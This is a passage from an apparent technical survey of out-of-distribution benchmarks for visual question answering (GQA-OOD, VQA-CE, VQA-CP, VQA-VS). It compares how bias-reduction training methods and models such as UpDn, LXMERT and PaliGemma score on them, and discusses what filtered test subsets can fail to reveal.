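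An example from the validation set shows this kind of error. The question is "What is the man on?", and the correct answer is "bridge". UpDn and MCAN answered "bike", BAN4 and MMN answered "bicycle", and the blind model answered "skateboard". Only LXMERT and a model with access to the image annotations answered correctly.

### Checking that the tail measures reliance on common answers

A low tail score could also mean that the tail questions are harder. Kervadec and colleagues therefore tested whether tail accuracy changed when they increased the bias in a model's training data.

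They trained UpDn on two versions of GQA's training set. The standard version is balanced, which means that the creators of GQA smoothed the distribution of answers. The raw version keeps the original imbalances and is ten times as large, so Kervadec and colleagues split it into ten parts, trained on each part and averaged the scores. They then compared overall accuracy with tail accuracy under three definitions of the tail:

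| Trained on | Overall | Widest tail | Narrower tail | Narrowest tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 60.7% | 45.4% | 33.8% | 24.6% |
| Unbalanced data | 59.8% | 41.9% | 29.5% | 18.3% |
| Difference in points | −0.9 | −3.5 | −4.3 | −6.3 |

The two models have almost the same overall accuracy, but their tail accuracy differs clearly, and the gap grows as the definition of the tail gets stricter. Both models answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the tail can't explain why one did worse. This is good evidence that tail accuracy responds to bias in the training data, although it covers only one architecture.

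The check is a small retraining experiment, because it changes the training data and compares the resulting models. The designers ran it once to validate their measure, so people who use GQA-OOD to test a finished model don't have to repeat it.

Kervadec and colleagues also plotted tail accuracy against $\alpha$. For ordinary models, tail accuracy falls steadily as the tail narrows, to about 30 points below overall accuracy. To find out why, they counted how often a model gives a common (head) answer to a tail question. LXMERT did this for 25% of tail questions at $\alpha = 1.2$ and for 42% at $\alpha = 0.3$, where the correct answers are rarer.

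The exception was VIS-ORACLE, a small Transformer that receives GQA's own annotations of the objects in the picture instead of an object detector's output. Its accuracy curve is nearly flat, and so is its curve for head answers given to tail questions. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that a model with perfect visual input can learn to reason with much less dependence on biases in the data.

That conclusion calls for caution because GQA's questions were generated from the same annotations that VIS-ORACLE receives. Its input therefore contains the information that determined the correct answers, which makes its task much easier than answering from a photograph. But the flat curve shows that tail questions are not inherently harder once the contents of the picture are known, so much of the tail deficit in ordinary models seems to start with vision. If a model can't recognize what a man is standing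 on, the most common answer is a sensible guess. This fits Reich and Schultz's finding that VQA models often don't receive the visual information they need.

The benchmark can also help show which types of question a model answers from bias. Kervadec and colleagues counted a correct rare answer as a sign of reasoning, and a common answer given when the correct one was rare as a sign of bias. By this measure, LXMERT relied on bias most often for open questions and comparisons, and seemed to reason on most other questions with two possible answers. These labels are only proxies, since a model can also guess a rare answer correctly, especially when there are only two options.

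### VQA-CE: questions on which every matching rule fails

GQA-OOD looks for rare answers given the question. It does not look for shortcuts that combine the question with the image, such as predicting "tennis" from "what", "sport" and a racket. VQA-CE targets these. Its name is short for VQA-CounterExamples, and Dancette and colleagues built it from VQA v2 as follows:

1. Encode each training example as a list of yes/no entries that record which words occur in the question, which objects a detector found in the image and what the answer is. The list covers about 13,000 words, 1,600 object labels and 3,000 answers.
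2. Search for combinations of entries that occur together in at least about eight training examples.
3. Turn each combination that includes an answer into a rule. The words and objects become the condition, and the answer becomes the prediction. For example, "what", "color", "plant" and "green" become the rule that a question containing "what", "color" and "plant" has the answer "green".
4. Remove every rule with a *confidence* below 30%, meaning that its prediction is correct for fewer than 30% of the training examples that match its condition.
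5. Prune the remaining rules. If two rules have the same condition but different answers, keep the one with the higher confidence. If a rule adds words or objects to another rule's condition, predicts the same answer and has a lower confidence, remove it.
6. Apply the surviving rules to the validation set and sort its items by the result.

For example, suppose the words "is" and "there" predict "yes" with 70% confidence and "no" with 30%. Pruning removes the rule for "no". If "is", "there" and "cat" together predict "yes" with only 60% confidence, pruning removes that rule too, because the shorter rule predicts the same answer with higher confidence.

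Dancette and colleagues combined the rules into a classifier and chose the thresholds that gave it the best overall accuracy, which were eight examples and 30%. About 1.12 million rules remained, far more than the roughly 413,000 training examples they came from, because many rules match the same example. About a million use both words and objects, 77,000 use only objects and 50,000 use only words.

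The last step divides the 214,354 validation items into three parts:

- 63,298 *counterexamples* (29.5%), which match at least one rule but for which every matching rule gives the wrong answer.
- 147,681 *easy* items (68.9%), for which at least one matching rule gives the correct answer.
- 3,375 items (1.6%) that match no rule. Dancette and colleagues leave these out of the comparison.

An item is a counterexample only if every rule that matches it predicts the wrong answer. If a picture of a racket comes with a question whose answer is "soccer", the racket rule fails, but the item still counts as easy if another matching rule predicts "soccer". The name "easy" is a little misleading, because a model would have to follow a correct rule rather than the others that match. Dancette and colleagues built a classifier from their rules that lets the matching rules vote in proportion to their confidence,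 and it scored only 61.13% on the easy items.

The rules vary in subtlety. One predicts "white" when a question contains "what", "color", "is" and "snow", and it is right for almost 96% of the 92 validation items it matches. It fails on a question about the color of a snow suit, which is pink. Another predicts "wii" when a question contains "what", "they" and "playing" and the image contains a controller. It is right for all 30 matching training examples and eight of the nine matching validation examples, but would presumably do much worse on images of other game consoles.

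Most yes/no questions are in the easy part, while most questions beginning with "what", "where" or "why" are counterexamples. But "yes" and "no" are still among the 30 most common answers to the counterexamples, so the filter does more than separate common answers from rare ones.

### What VQA-CE found for ordinary models

All the models in this table were trained on the VQA v2 training set (ViLBERT after pretraining on captioned images). The accuracies are percentages:

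| Model | Overall | Counterexamples | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier made from the rules | 42.26 | 0.00 | 61.13 |
| Image-only model | 23.70 | 1.58 | 33.58 |
| Blind model | 44.12 | 11.59 | 58.61 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 26.64 | 68.45 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 33.91 | 76.69 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 32.91 | 77.65 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 39.24 | 80.50 |

The zero in the first row follows from the construction. The other scores are measured, and the four models that use both the question and the image all score about 29 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. Dancette and colleagues conclude that the models exploit shortcuts despite their different designs. Some of the drop must also come from the mix of questions, because a set with few yes/no questions is harder to guess on, and the table alone doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

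Comparing two models on the same items avoids part of this problem. BLOCK combines the question and the image in a more elaborate way than UpDn, and it scores 0.37 points higher overall. It gains 0.96 points on the easy items and loses 1.00 on the counterexamples. Weighted by the size of each part, this gives

$$0.689 \times 0.96 - 0.295 \times 1.00 \approx 0.37,$$

so the whole of BLOCK's advantage comes from the easy items. Dancette and colleagues suggest that its design is better at capturing shortcuts. They do not report how much the scores vary between training runs, however, and a difference of one point could come from an unlucky run. ViLBERT is a clearer case, with a lead over UpDn of 5.33 points on the counterexamples and 3.81 on the easy items. Dancette and colleagues think that pretraining on external data may explain this, although ViLBERT also has a different architecture.

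Comparing the models' answers with the rules' predictions gives more direct evidence of shortcut use. Dancette and colleagues looked for rules that always gave the same answer as a trained model, even when both were wrong. One such rule predicts "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the detector finds a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matches 55 validation items and is wrong for about seven of them, but UpDn and ViLBERT answered "surfing" every time. A similar rule predicts "skateboarding" for 31 items and is wrong for four, and both models always agreed with it. The blind model never did, so the words alone can't explain the agreement. These are the most striking cases from a search through more than a million rules, so they show that the models follow some shortcuts, but not how often.

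The object detector introduces some errors. In one counterexample, it labeled a scooter as a skateboard, which caused a rule to match the item wrongly. Dancette and colleagues checked counterexamples by hand and found that only a minority were ambiguous or wrongly annotated. They also rebuilt the set using human object labels from MS COCO instead of the detector's. Scores on the counterexamples rose by about four points for UpDn, BLOCK and ViLBERT and by about two for SAN, but the pattern stayed the same, with BLOCK still scoring below UpDn on the counterexamples (37.06% against 37.77%) and above it on the easy items. Results were also similar on the first version of VQA, where UpDn scored 62.83% overall and 31.71% on the counterexamples.

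### Scores for newer models

The results so far date from 2020 and 2021. The most recent scores on either set seem to be for PaliGemma-3B, a relatively small vision-language model from Google. No scores for the leading models of 2026 appear to have been published. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, tested PaliGemma before and after fine-tuning it on VQA v2 with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights:

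| PaliGemma-3B | VQA v2 validation set | VQA-CE | VQA-CP v2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 54.42% | 30.68% | 54.29% |
| Fine-tuned on VQA v2 | 86.29% | 71.73% | 86.21% |

After fine-tuning, PaliGemma scored 71.73% on the counterexamples, compared with ViLBERT's 39.24%. PaliGemma's score on the counterexamples was 14.6 points below its overall score, a gap about half the size of ViLBERT's. The counterexamples make up 29.5% of the validation set, so PaliGemma's accuracy on the remaining items must have been about 92%.

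There is reason to treat these scores cautiously, because Huang and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the VQA v2 validation set, which contains all the counterexamples. In another experiment, they trained all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the data and reported 95.80% on the validation set, nearly ten points more than with LoRA on the full data. Such a high score suggests that some validation items may have leaked into the training data, which would also make the VQA-CE score unreliable.

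In the first row, PaliGemma scored almost 24 points lower on the counterexamples than overall, before any fine-tuning on VQA v2. It may have learned similar shortcuts during pretraining, or the counterexamples may be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Either way, a model's drop on the counterexamples doesn't measure only what it learned from the VQA v2 training set.

VQA-CP is designed for retraining, and a model that never trained on its rearranged training set doesn't face its distribution shift, which exists only between its own training and test sets. In the VQA-CP column, PaliGemma's scores without this retraining are within 0.15 points of its scores on the VQA v2 validation set. The VQA-CP test set also takes items from both the training and validation sets of VQA v2. If it took them in proportion to the sizes of those sets, about two-thirds of its items were in PaliGemma's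 fine-tuning data.

To test on GQA-OOD, the same study fine-tuned PaliGemma on a tenth of GQA's training set. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 41.44% to 67.00% on GQA and from 29.33% to 53.97% on GQA-OOD. The study doesn't report separate head and tail scores for GQA-OOD, so its result can't be compared directly with LXMERT's 49.8% on the tail.

### What testing without retraining makes possible

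The most important benefit is that both scores describe the same model. Consider two bad strategies for the invented group of rose questions:

| Strategy | Head (60 questions) | Tail (40 questions) | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "red" | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Always answer "white" | 0% | 50% | 20% |

Someone who looked only at the tail would prefer the model that always answers "white". This strategy is a mild form of the inverted guessing that worked so well on VQA-CP. GQA-OOD can't prevent it, but the head score reveals it immediately. With VQA-CP, researchers usually trained a second model, which could hide the damage to the first.

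Reporting both scores also makes real improvements easier to judge. *X-GGM* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed a training method that raised LXMERT's tail accuracy from 49.80% to 52.47%, while its head accuracy fell only from 57.70% to 57.51%. The model therefore improved on rare answers without losing much accuracy on common ones, although on a tail of 1,063 questions the gain is only about 28 more correct answers.

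GQA-OOD also has the shifted validation set that VQA-CP lacks. Researchers can choose a model's settings using the 17,163 tail questions in that set and keep the testdev questions for the final measurement. VQA-CE has no separate validation set either, because it is a single set taken from data that researchers often use for validation.

Filtering the evaluation set also saves work and computation. The official repository, *GQA-OOD*, provides separate files for the head, the tail and both together, in a format that works with GQA's own evaluation script. For VQA-CE, anyone who has saved a model's answers to the VQA v2 validation questions can average the scores over the listed items without running the model again. One set of answers is also enough to plot tail accuracy against $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the shift, whereas a retraining protocol would need a new training set and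 a new model for each point.

Filtering the evaluation set avoids the most retraining when the model is pretrained. Dancette and colleagues reported no VQA-CP score for ViLBERT, explaining that its developers had pretrained it on balanced data, but they could still test it on the counterexamples. In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma on VQA v2 alone and then ran nine OOD tests, including VQA-CE.

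However, filtering doesn't always avoid retraining. LXMERT's original pretraining data included items from the GQA validation set, so Kervadec and colleagues removed these items before pretraining the model for their validation experiments. They could do this because they knew what the pretraining data contained and were able to repeat the training.

Finally, filtered sets contain only regularities that are already in the original data. The complete reversal of answers in VQA-CP, by contrast, is unlikely in practice. In GQA-OOD, most roses are still red, and a model has to recognize the exceptions without unlearning the rule. VQA-CE likewise leaves the training set intact, so rackets in it still nearly always indicate tennis. A developer can use VQA-CE to find questions that a model trained on VQA v2 gets wrong, including questions that a user could plausibly ask about an ordinary photograph.

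## Do methods that win after retraining also win on filtered tests?

Methods that win after retraining mostly do not win on filtered tests. Bias-reduction methods that gain up to 19 points on VQA-CP v2 gain at most half a point on the counterexamples in VQA-CE. The methods tested on GQA-OOD made the model worse on rare answers. Published experiments rule out only some of the possible explanations.

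### How the methods work

The methods below change how a model trains, and most researchers applied them to UpDn.

RUBi adds a second branch during training that receives only the question. It turns this branch's prediction into a mask and multiplies the main model's answer scores by it. If the question alone points to the right answer, the mask favors that answer, so the error is small and the main model learns little from the example. The main model learns more from examples where the question alone is misleading, because the error is large. Researchers remove the branch before testing.

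LMH takes the language prior from counts instead of a second network. Let $f(a \mid q,v)$ be the main model's probability for answer $a$, and $b(a \mid q)$ the share of training questions of the same type that have this answer. During training, the prediction is

$$\hat p(a) \propto f(a \mid q,v)\; b(a \mid q)^{g},$$

and at test time only $f$ remains. The simplest version, BP, fixes the weight $g$ at 1. LM lets the model choose $g$ for each example, and LMH adds a penalty (on entropy, hence the H) that stops the model from choosing a weight near zero and so ignoring $b$.

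Depending on the weight $g$, the main model can learn a prior, ignore it or reverse it. Consider an idealized case with a fixed weight, where 90% of the training answers to one type of question are "no", 10% are "yes", and the image gives no information about the answer. Training pushes the combined prediction towards 90% "no". With $g=0$, the main model has to learn the 90% itself. With $g=1$, $b$ supplies it and the main model settles at 50%. With $g=2$, $b^2$ favors "no" by 81 to 1, so the main model must favor "yes" by 9 to 1 to bring the combination back to 9 to 1 for "no", and it therefore predicts the rare answer when used without $b$.

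CSS creates extra training examples by masking the most important objects in an image or the most important words in a question, and gives these examples different answers from the original. LMH+CSS combines CSS with LMH. LfF ("Learning from Failure") trains two networks together. One learns whatever is easiest, and the other gives more weight to the examples that the first gets wrong. LfF doesn't need a description of the bias in advance.

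### Large gains on VQA-CP, small ones elsewhere

Dancette and colleagues trained these methods on the ordinary VQA v2 training set and scored them on VQA-CE, with VQA-CP v2 results for comparison. Kervadec and colleagues trained RUBi, BP and LM on GQA and scored them on GQA-OOD. In this table, the first row gives UpDn's accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the change in points when a method is added to UpDn:

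| Method | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 overall | VQA-CE counterexamples | GQA-OOD tail | GQA-OOD head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| RUBi | +4.49 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −6.4 | −8.3 |
| LMH (LM on GQA-OOD) | +12.31 | −2.37 | +0.35 | −9.9 | −13.2 |
| LMH+CSS | +19.21 | −9.97 | +0.45 | – | – |
| LfF | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.36 | – | – |
| Random-image regularizer | +15.63 | −0.18 | +0.50 | – | – |
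| Shrestha and colleagues' zeroing method | +8.76 | −0.56 | −0.65 | – | – |

LMH+CSS raises accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.74% to 58.95%. When trained on ordinary data, it scores about 285 more marks than UpDn on the 63,298 counterexamples and about 21,600 fewer on the 147,681 easy items. The loss may be smaller with another implementation, since Ma and colleagues report 59.91% for LMH+CSS on VQA v2, while Dancette's team measured 53.55% with its own.

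The ranking of the methods partly carries over. The two methods with the largest gains on VQA-CP also have the largest gains on the counterexamples, but those gains are 30 to 40 times smaller. They are also fragile. When Dancette and colleagues rebuilt the counterexamples with human object labels, the gain for LMH+CSS became a loss of 0.50 points. On the first version of VQA, the random-image regularizer lost 0.62 points. Only LMH and LfF gained on all three sets. LMH's gains ranged from 0.05 to 1.09 points, and LfF's from 0.34 to 0.41. LfF is also the only method in the table that brings no improvement on VQA-CP. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell gains this small from chance.

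The losses on GQA-OOD are much too large to be due to chance. LM scored 32.2% on the tail, against 42.1% for UpDn, and both scores varied by only about one point between runs. Kervadec and colleagues contrast this with LM's 52.0% on VQA-CP v2. That figure seems to belong to LMH, because Si and colleagues report 52.01% for LMH on the same benchmark. If so, the contrast is between two versions of the method.

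The relative gap between head and tail is misleading here without the accuracies themselves. It narrowed from 16.6% for UpDn to 11.5% for LM because LM lost more accuracy on common answers than on rare ones.

### VQA-VS: one training set and nine shifted tests

The two filtered sets differ from VQA-CP in so many ways that their results alone can't explain the disagreement. VQA-VS lies between the two designs, which makes it more informative. Si and colleagues pooled the training and validation sets of VQA v2 and divided them at random into 461,124 training items, 32,723 validation items and 164,264 test items. They then filtered the test items nine times, once for each kind of shortcut:

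- Four kinds use only the question: its type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, or the type with a keyword.
- Two use only the image: a key object or a pair of objects.
- Three combine the modalities: a key object with the question type, with a keyword, or with both.

For "What color is the banana?", the type is "what color" and the keyword is "banana". The keyword is the word most strongly associated with the correct answer. If $f(w)$ examples contain the word $w$, $f(a)$ have the answer $a$, $f(w,a)$ have both, and there are $K$ examples in total, the strength of the association is

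$$\log \frac{f(w,a)}{f(w)\,f(a)/K}.$$

The denominator is the number of examples expected to have both by chance. Suppose 200 of 100,000 examples contain "banana", 2,000 have the answer "yellow" and 120 have both. Chance would produce four, so the association is $\log(120/4) = \log 30 \approx 3.4$. The procedure chooses key objects in a similar way.

Si and colleagues group items that share a keyword (or type, or object), then select rare answers as in GQA-OOD, with the same thresholds. The resulting sets have 9,249 to 42,806 items. The sets overlap (79% of the items in the question-type set are also in the key-object set), so the nine scores are not independent.

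VQA-VS requires training a new model because about two-thirds of its test items come from the VQA v2 training set, and a model trained on VQA v2 has already seen them with their answers. But one training run is enough for all nine out-of-distribution tests and the in-distribution test, and the training data keep their ordinary distribution.

The next table gives accuracies in percent. SSL is the auxiliary-task method from the discussion of model selection. LPF reduces how much the model learns from frequent answers, by an adjustable amount. S-MRL is another VQA model without bias reduction.

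| Model | Question-type set | Mean of nine OOD sets | In-distribution test | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 32.43 | 46.80 | 65.20 | 41.57 |
| UpDn + LMH | 33.36 | 45.85 | 56.89 | 52.01 |
| UpDn + SSL | 31.41 | 45.62 | 64.81 | 57.59 |
| UpDn + LPF, weak | 29.92 | 45.03 | 62.73 | 52.07 |
| UpDn + LPF, strong | 28.51 | 43.31 | 54.72 | 55.67 |
| S-MRL | 27.33 | 42.65 | 62.03 | 37.23 |
| S-MRL + RUBi | 21.79 | 38.73 | 59.09 | 48.08 |
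| LXMERT | 36.46 | 53.70 | 72.21 | 47.19 |

Every bias-reduction method in the table beats its base model by at least ten points on VQA-CP but has a lower average score than that model across the nine sets. Whether it is better to add a bias-reduction method to an old model or to use a pretrained one also depends on the test. UpDn with SSL is ten points ahead of LXMERT on VQA-CP but eight points behind on VQA-VS. Some of LXMERT's lead on VQA-VS may come from familiarity, since its pretraining data include images and sentences from MS COCO, the source of VQA's photographs.

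Si and colleagues have evidence that changes in training can affect accuracy on rare answers, so the filtered sets are not simply too hard for any training method to make a difference. When they raised the share of training examples with common answers while keeping the size of the training set constant, UpDn's accuracy on the rare answers fell substantially for every kind of shortcut.

### Inversion, or a different shortcut?

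VQA-CP tests for a shortcut from the question type to the answer, while most of the rules behind VQA-CE combine words in the question with objects in the image. A method that suppresses the first kind of shortcut won't necessarily stop a model from answering "tennis" when the image contains a racket. Dancette and colleagues show that the two tests penalize different things. The classifier built from their rules scores zero on VQA-CE's counterexamples but 22.64% on VQA-CP, above the blind model's 15.95%.

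But this can't explain most of the disagreement. The question-type set in VQA-VS uses the same 65 question types as VQA-CP, yet LMH gains 0.93 points on it, compared with 10.44 on VQA-CP. SSL gains 16.02 points on VQA-CP but loses 1.02 on the question-type set, and RUBi gains 10.85 but loses 5.54. On GQA, Kervadec and colleagues gave BP and LM the answer frequencies for the local groups that define the tail, so the methods were correcting for the right bias, but they still lost about ten points.

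The type of shortcut has a small effect. LMH beats UpDn on three of the nine sets in VQA-VS (question type, key object and pair of objects). A variant that learns its bias from the whole question beats UpDn on five others, all involving keywords. All of these gains are under one point. Another variant, meant to remove bias that comes from the image, does worse than UpDn on all nine sets, including the image-based ones.

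Dancette and colleagues favor a different explanation, that most of the methods rely on the inversion of answers between training and test in VQA-CP. Results for LPF at two strengths support this. Suppressing common answers more strongly raises accuracy by 3.60 points on VQA-CP, where those answers are almost always wrong, but lowers it by 1.41 points on the question-type set and by 8.01 points in-distribution.

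The mix of questions is also consistent with inverted guessing as an explanation. Inverted guessing helps mainly on questions with two likely answers, and the filters behind VQA-CE and GQA-OOD both remove many of these. When Teney and colleagues tested only the "other" questions in VQA-CP, the random-image regularizer gained just two points, so much of the disagreement between VQA-CP and the filtered tests disappears for that method once VQA-CP is limited to those questions.

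Two results fit this explanation less well. The idealized calculation above predicts some gain on VQA-CP for BP, which should at least neutralize the prior, but BP scored 39.9% against 40.1% for UpDn. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only branch at test time, accuracy on VQA-CP was 47.6%, higher than the 44.2% they list for ordinary RUBi. If RUBi worked only by removing the prior, keeping the branch should lower accuracy. The 47.6% varied by 3.7 points between runs, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the inversion is not the whole explanation. On GQA-OOD, keeping the branch brought tail accuracy back to UpDn's 42.1%.

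### The size of the shift and the choice of settings

Perhaps the methods work only when the shift is large. In VQA-CP, no combination of question type and answer appears in both training and test, so a model that follows the prior loses more accuracy there, and a correction can recover more.

GQA-OOD allows a partial test, because lowering $\alpha$ restricts the tail to rarer answers. Kervadec and colleagues found that RUBi, BP and LM lose accuracy mainly when the tail is wide and score almost the same as UpDn on the rarest answers. A stronger shift removes most of this loss, but it doesn't produce a gain like the one on VQA-CP.

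This test changes only the evaluation data, while VQA-CP also has a more lopsided training set than ordinary data, which gives a bias-reduction method more to correct. Kervadec's team trained these methods on the balanced version of GQA and used the unbalanced version only for plain UpDn. None of the studies discussed here trained RUBi and LM on the unbalanced version and measured tail accuracy, which would show whether the methods help when the bias is stronger but the test still contains natural exceptions.

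They also do not separate the size of the shift from the inversion, because VQA-CP creates both in the same step. For yes/no questions, the two are hard to separate even in principle, since making "no" much rarer makes "yes" much more common. With open questions, a designer could separate them by making "white" 40% of the training answers but 5% of the test answers, keeping "black" common in both, and then increasing the shift gradually.

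The last possible explanation is poorly chosen settings. Researchers developed most of these methods on VQA-CP, usually choosing settings by the score on its test set, and those settings may be too strong for ordinary data. Dancette and colleagues do not report retuning the methods for VQA v2. Their VQA-CP score for the random-image regularizer is identical to the one Teney and colleagues got with $\lambda = 12$. That setting lowered UpDn's VQA v2 score by 2.69 points in Teney and colleagues' study, but Dancette and colleagues report a drop of 0.18, so the VQA-CP and VQA v2 scores in that row may come from different regularizer strengths.

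Better settings would reduce the losses, since any of these methods becomes harmless if its effect is weak enough, but it is less clear that they would produce gains. Kervadec and colleagues tried several weights for LM's entropy penalty on GQA and got the best results without any penalty, yet LM still scored ten points below UpDn on the tail. The weaker version of LPF also scores below UpDn on VQA-VS. Choosing models on the OOD test sets turned SSL's loss against UpDn into a small gain, but the change was 1.42 points, compared with SSL's 16-point advantage on VQA-CP.

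### Methods that came later

A later method can do well on both kinds of test. X-GGM, the training method that raised LXMERT's tail accuracy on GQA-OOD to 52.47%, perturbs the model's internal representation of an image so that it encounters new combinations of objects and attributes, such as brown broccoli. Jiang and colleagues also applied it to UpDn:

| UpDn | Without X-GGM | With X-GGM |
|---|---|---|
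| VQA-CP v2, all questions | 38.82% | 45.71% |
| VQA-CP v2, yes/no | 42.98% | 43.48% |
| VQA-CP v2, "other" | 43.95% | 52.34% |
| VQA-CP v2, held-out in-distribution items | 64.73% | 67.16% |
| GQA-OOD tail | 42.10% | 45.99% |
| GQA-OOD head | 49.10% | 49.90% |

The gain on VQA-CP is smaller than LMH's, but little of it comes from yes/no questions, and accuracy on the held-out items rises too. Inverted guessing produces the opposite pattern. The comparison is weaker because Jiang and colleagues took UpDn's baseline scores from earlier papers and, for each benchmark, used a different value of one setting, chosen to give the best OOD result. With LXMERT, the average gain across nine values of that setting was still 3.76 points on "other" questions in VQA-CP and 1.54 on the GQA-OOD tail.

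The same study contains a disagreement in the other direction. VILLA, which trains a model on deliberately perturbed inputs, lowered LXMERT's accuracy on VQA-CP from 63.90% to 48.06% but left its tail accuracy on GQA-OOD almost unchanged (49.80% to 49.95%). Most of the drop on VQA-CP again came from yes/no questions, where accuracy fell from 80.45% to 42.66%, while accuracy on "other" questions fell by about one point. The 63.90% baseline is puzzlingly high, because Si and colleagues measured only 47.19% for LXMERT on VQA-CP.

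Few other studies allow this comparison. *Adaptive loose optimization for robust question answering* (2023) evaluates its method on VQA-CP, VQA v2 and GQA-OOD, but many papers still pair VQA-CP only with an ordinary VQA dataset. *TPCL* (2024), for example, compares bias-reduction methods by their scores on VQA-CP v2 and VQA v2. It also argues that its method resolves the bias because the predicted answers have nearly the same distribution as the test answers, but a model that reversed the training prior could also achieve this. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* uses both versions of VQA-CP and the ordinary VQA datasets, and cites RUBi and LMH among recent state-of-the-art methods.

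In their survey, Ma and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on the other OOD sets, and they encourage more. Their table doesn't help with the comparison because it lists overall accuracies for VQA-CE and GQA-OOD, not scores on the counterexamples or the tail. By overall accuracy, the random-image regularizer ranks below plain UpDn on VQA-CE, although it scores higher on the counterexamples.

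The question is still open for the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. We can't answer it from the PaliGemma results on these datasets because they involve no training on VQA-CP's rearranged training set.

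## What can a score on a filtered subset fail to show?

A model can lose accuracy on a filtered subset without relying on a shortcut, and it can do well there while relying on a shortcut that the filter doesn't target. Testers can correct for many of these problems without retraining the model, but some corrections require new data or other models for comparison.

### When the picture doesn't settle the answer

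GQA-OOD and VQA-CE both use the correct answer to decide which subset an item belongs to, so their subset scores can mislead when a picture is ambiguous. Suppose 100 pictures show a cup from the side, the question is "What is in the cup?", and nothing visible separates coffee from tea. "Coffee" is correct for 80 of them and "tea" for 20. A model can do no better than to answer "coffee" every time, which is right 80% of the time. GQA-OOD's rule would put the coffee pictures in the head and the tea pictures in the tail, so this model would score 100% on the head and 0% on the tail, even though it missed no visual evidence.

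A gap between head and tail accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignores the image, because weak visual evidence can also produce one. Suppose a spoon is three times as likely to lie beside a cup of tea as beside a cup of coffee. If the odds are 4 to 1 for coffee before considering the spoon, they are 4 to 3 for coffee after. A model that weighs the spoon correctly will answer "coffee" every time and miss every tea picture.

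Averaging the two scores helps. A model that can't tell these pictures apart answers "coffee" with some probability $q$, whatever the picture shows. It scores $q$ on the head and $1-q$ on the tail, and the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(q + (1-q)\big) = 50\%$$

for any $q$. An average clearly above 50% shows that the model gets some information from the pictures. The reverse doesn't hold, because the model that weighed the spoon correctly also averages 50%.

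Another remedy is to remove the ambiguous items. VQA v2 has ten human answers per question, so a tester can drop counterexamples on which the annotators disagreed. GQA has only one answer per question, so a tester can't check for disagreement. The model with perfect object annotations can't reliably identify the ambiguous questions either, because the annotations may name things that nobody could recognize in the photograph.

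### Harder questions and wrong labels

A filter can change the mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose a model answers easy questions with 90% accuracy and hard ones with 50%, and the full set contains equal numbers of each, so the model scores 70%. If the filtered subset has four hard questions for every easy one, the model scores $0.2 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 50 = 58\%$. The score drops 12 points even though the model's accuracy on each kind of question is unchanged. A tester who can tell the two kinds apart can avoid this drop by comparing scores within each kind.

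*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) reports a shift of this sort in image classification. It gives each picture a confusion score based on a model's class probabilities, and finds that scores are higher on average in OOD datasets than in the in-distribution test set. Error rates rise with the score, so the paper attributes much of the drop in accuracy to the larger share of confusing pictures. But a picture can be confusing because the model relies on a shortcut. If the model associates sea backgrounds with ships, for example, a picture of something else at sea may confuse it. A tester who removed every hard picture might therefore also remove the ones that expose the shortcut.

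Wrong labels can also collect in the subset. If an annotator enters "blue" for a yellow banana by mistake, the item has a rare answer for its group and contradicts the rules that predict "yellow", so either kind of filter is likely to keep it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items (5%) have wrong labels, a filter keeps 300 items, and all 50 survive. A sixth of the subset is then mislabeled. Consider a model that gives the true answer to 90% of the questions in every part of the data, but earns nothing on mislabeled items:

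| Part of the data | Items | Mislabeled | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1,000 | 50 | 85.5% |
| Filtered subset | 300 | 50 | 75% |
| The rest | 700 | 0 | 90% |

The labels alone produce the gap of 15 points between the subset and the rest.

Human ratings in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* give some idea of how often GQA's labels are wrong. Five people judged each of ViLBERT's answers to 10,000 GQA questions. After fine-tuning on GQA, one version of the model gave 128 answers that matched the label but that at least four raters rejected, and the other gave 86. This is only about 1% of the questions, but the count leaves out wrong labels that the model didn't reproduce, and it includes some questions that are vague rather than mislabeled. Checking labels by hand, as Dancette's team did with counterexamples from VQA-CE, would address this problem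 and takes less work for a subset than for the full set.

### Items chosen because a model got them wrong

Some test sets depend on the errors of a particular model. *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead et al., 2023) mentions two VQA benchmarks, AdVQA and A-VQA, for which people and a model together produced adversarial questions. A filter can create the same kind of dependence by keeping only the items that an existing model got wrong, in which case that model scores 0% by construction.

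Other models suffer to the extent that they make the same errors. Suppose each of the models below answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and the filter keeps the 300 items that model A got wrong:

| Invented model | Errors shared with A | Score on the subset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0% |
| A, retrained with a new random seed | 240 | 20% |
| B, a similar design | 200 | 33% |
| C, whose errors are unrelated to A's | 90 | 70% |

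All four are equally accurate on the full set, so their ranking on the subset reflects only how much they resemble A. The second row shows how this can mislead someone testing a bias-reduction method. If a developer adds the method to A, retrains it and sees the score rise from 0% to 20%, the method may have done nothing, because retraining A without it would have raised the score just as much.

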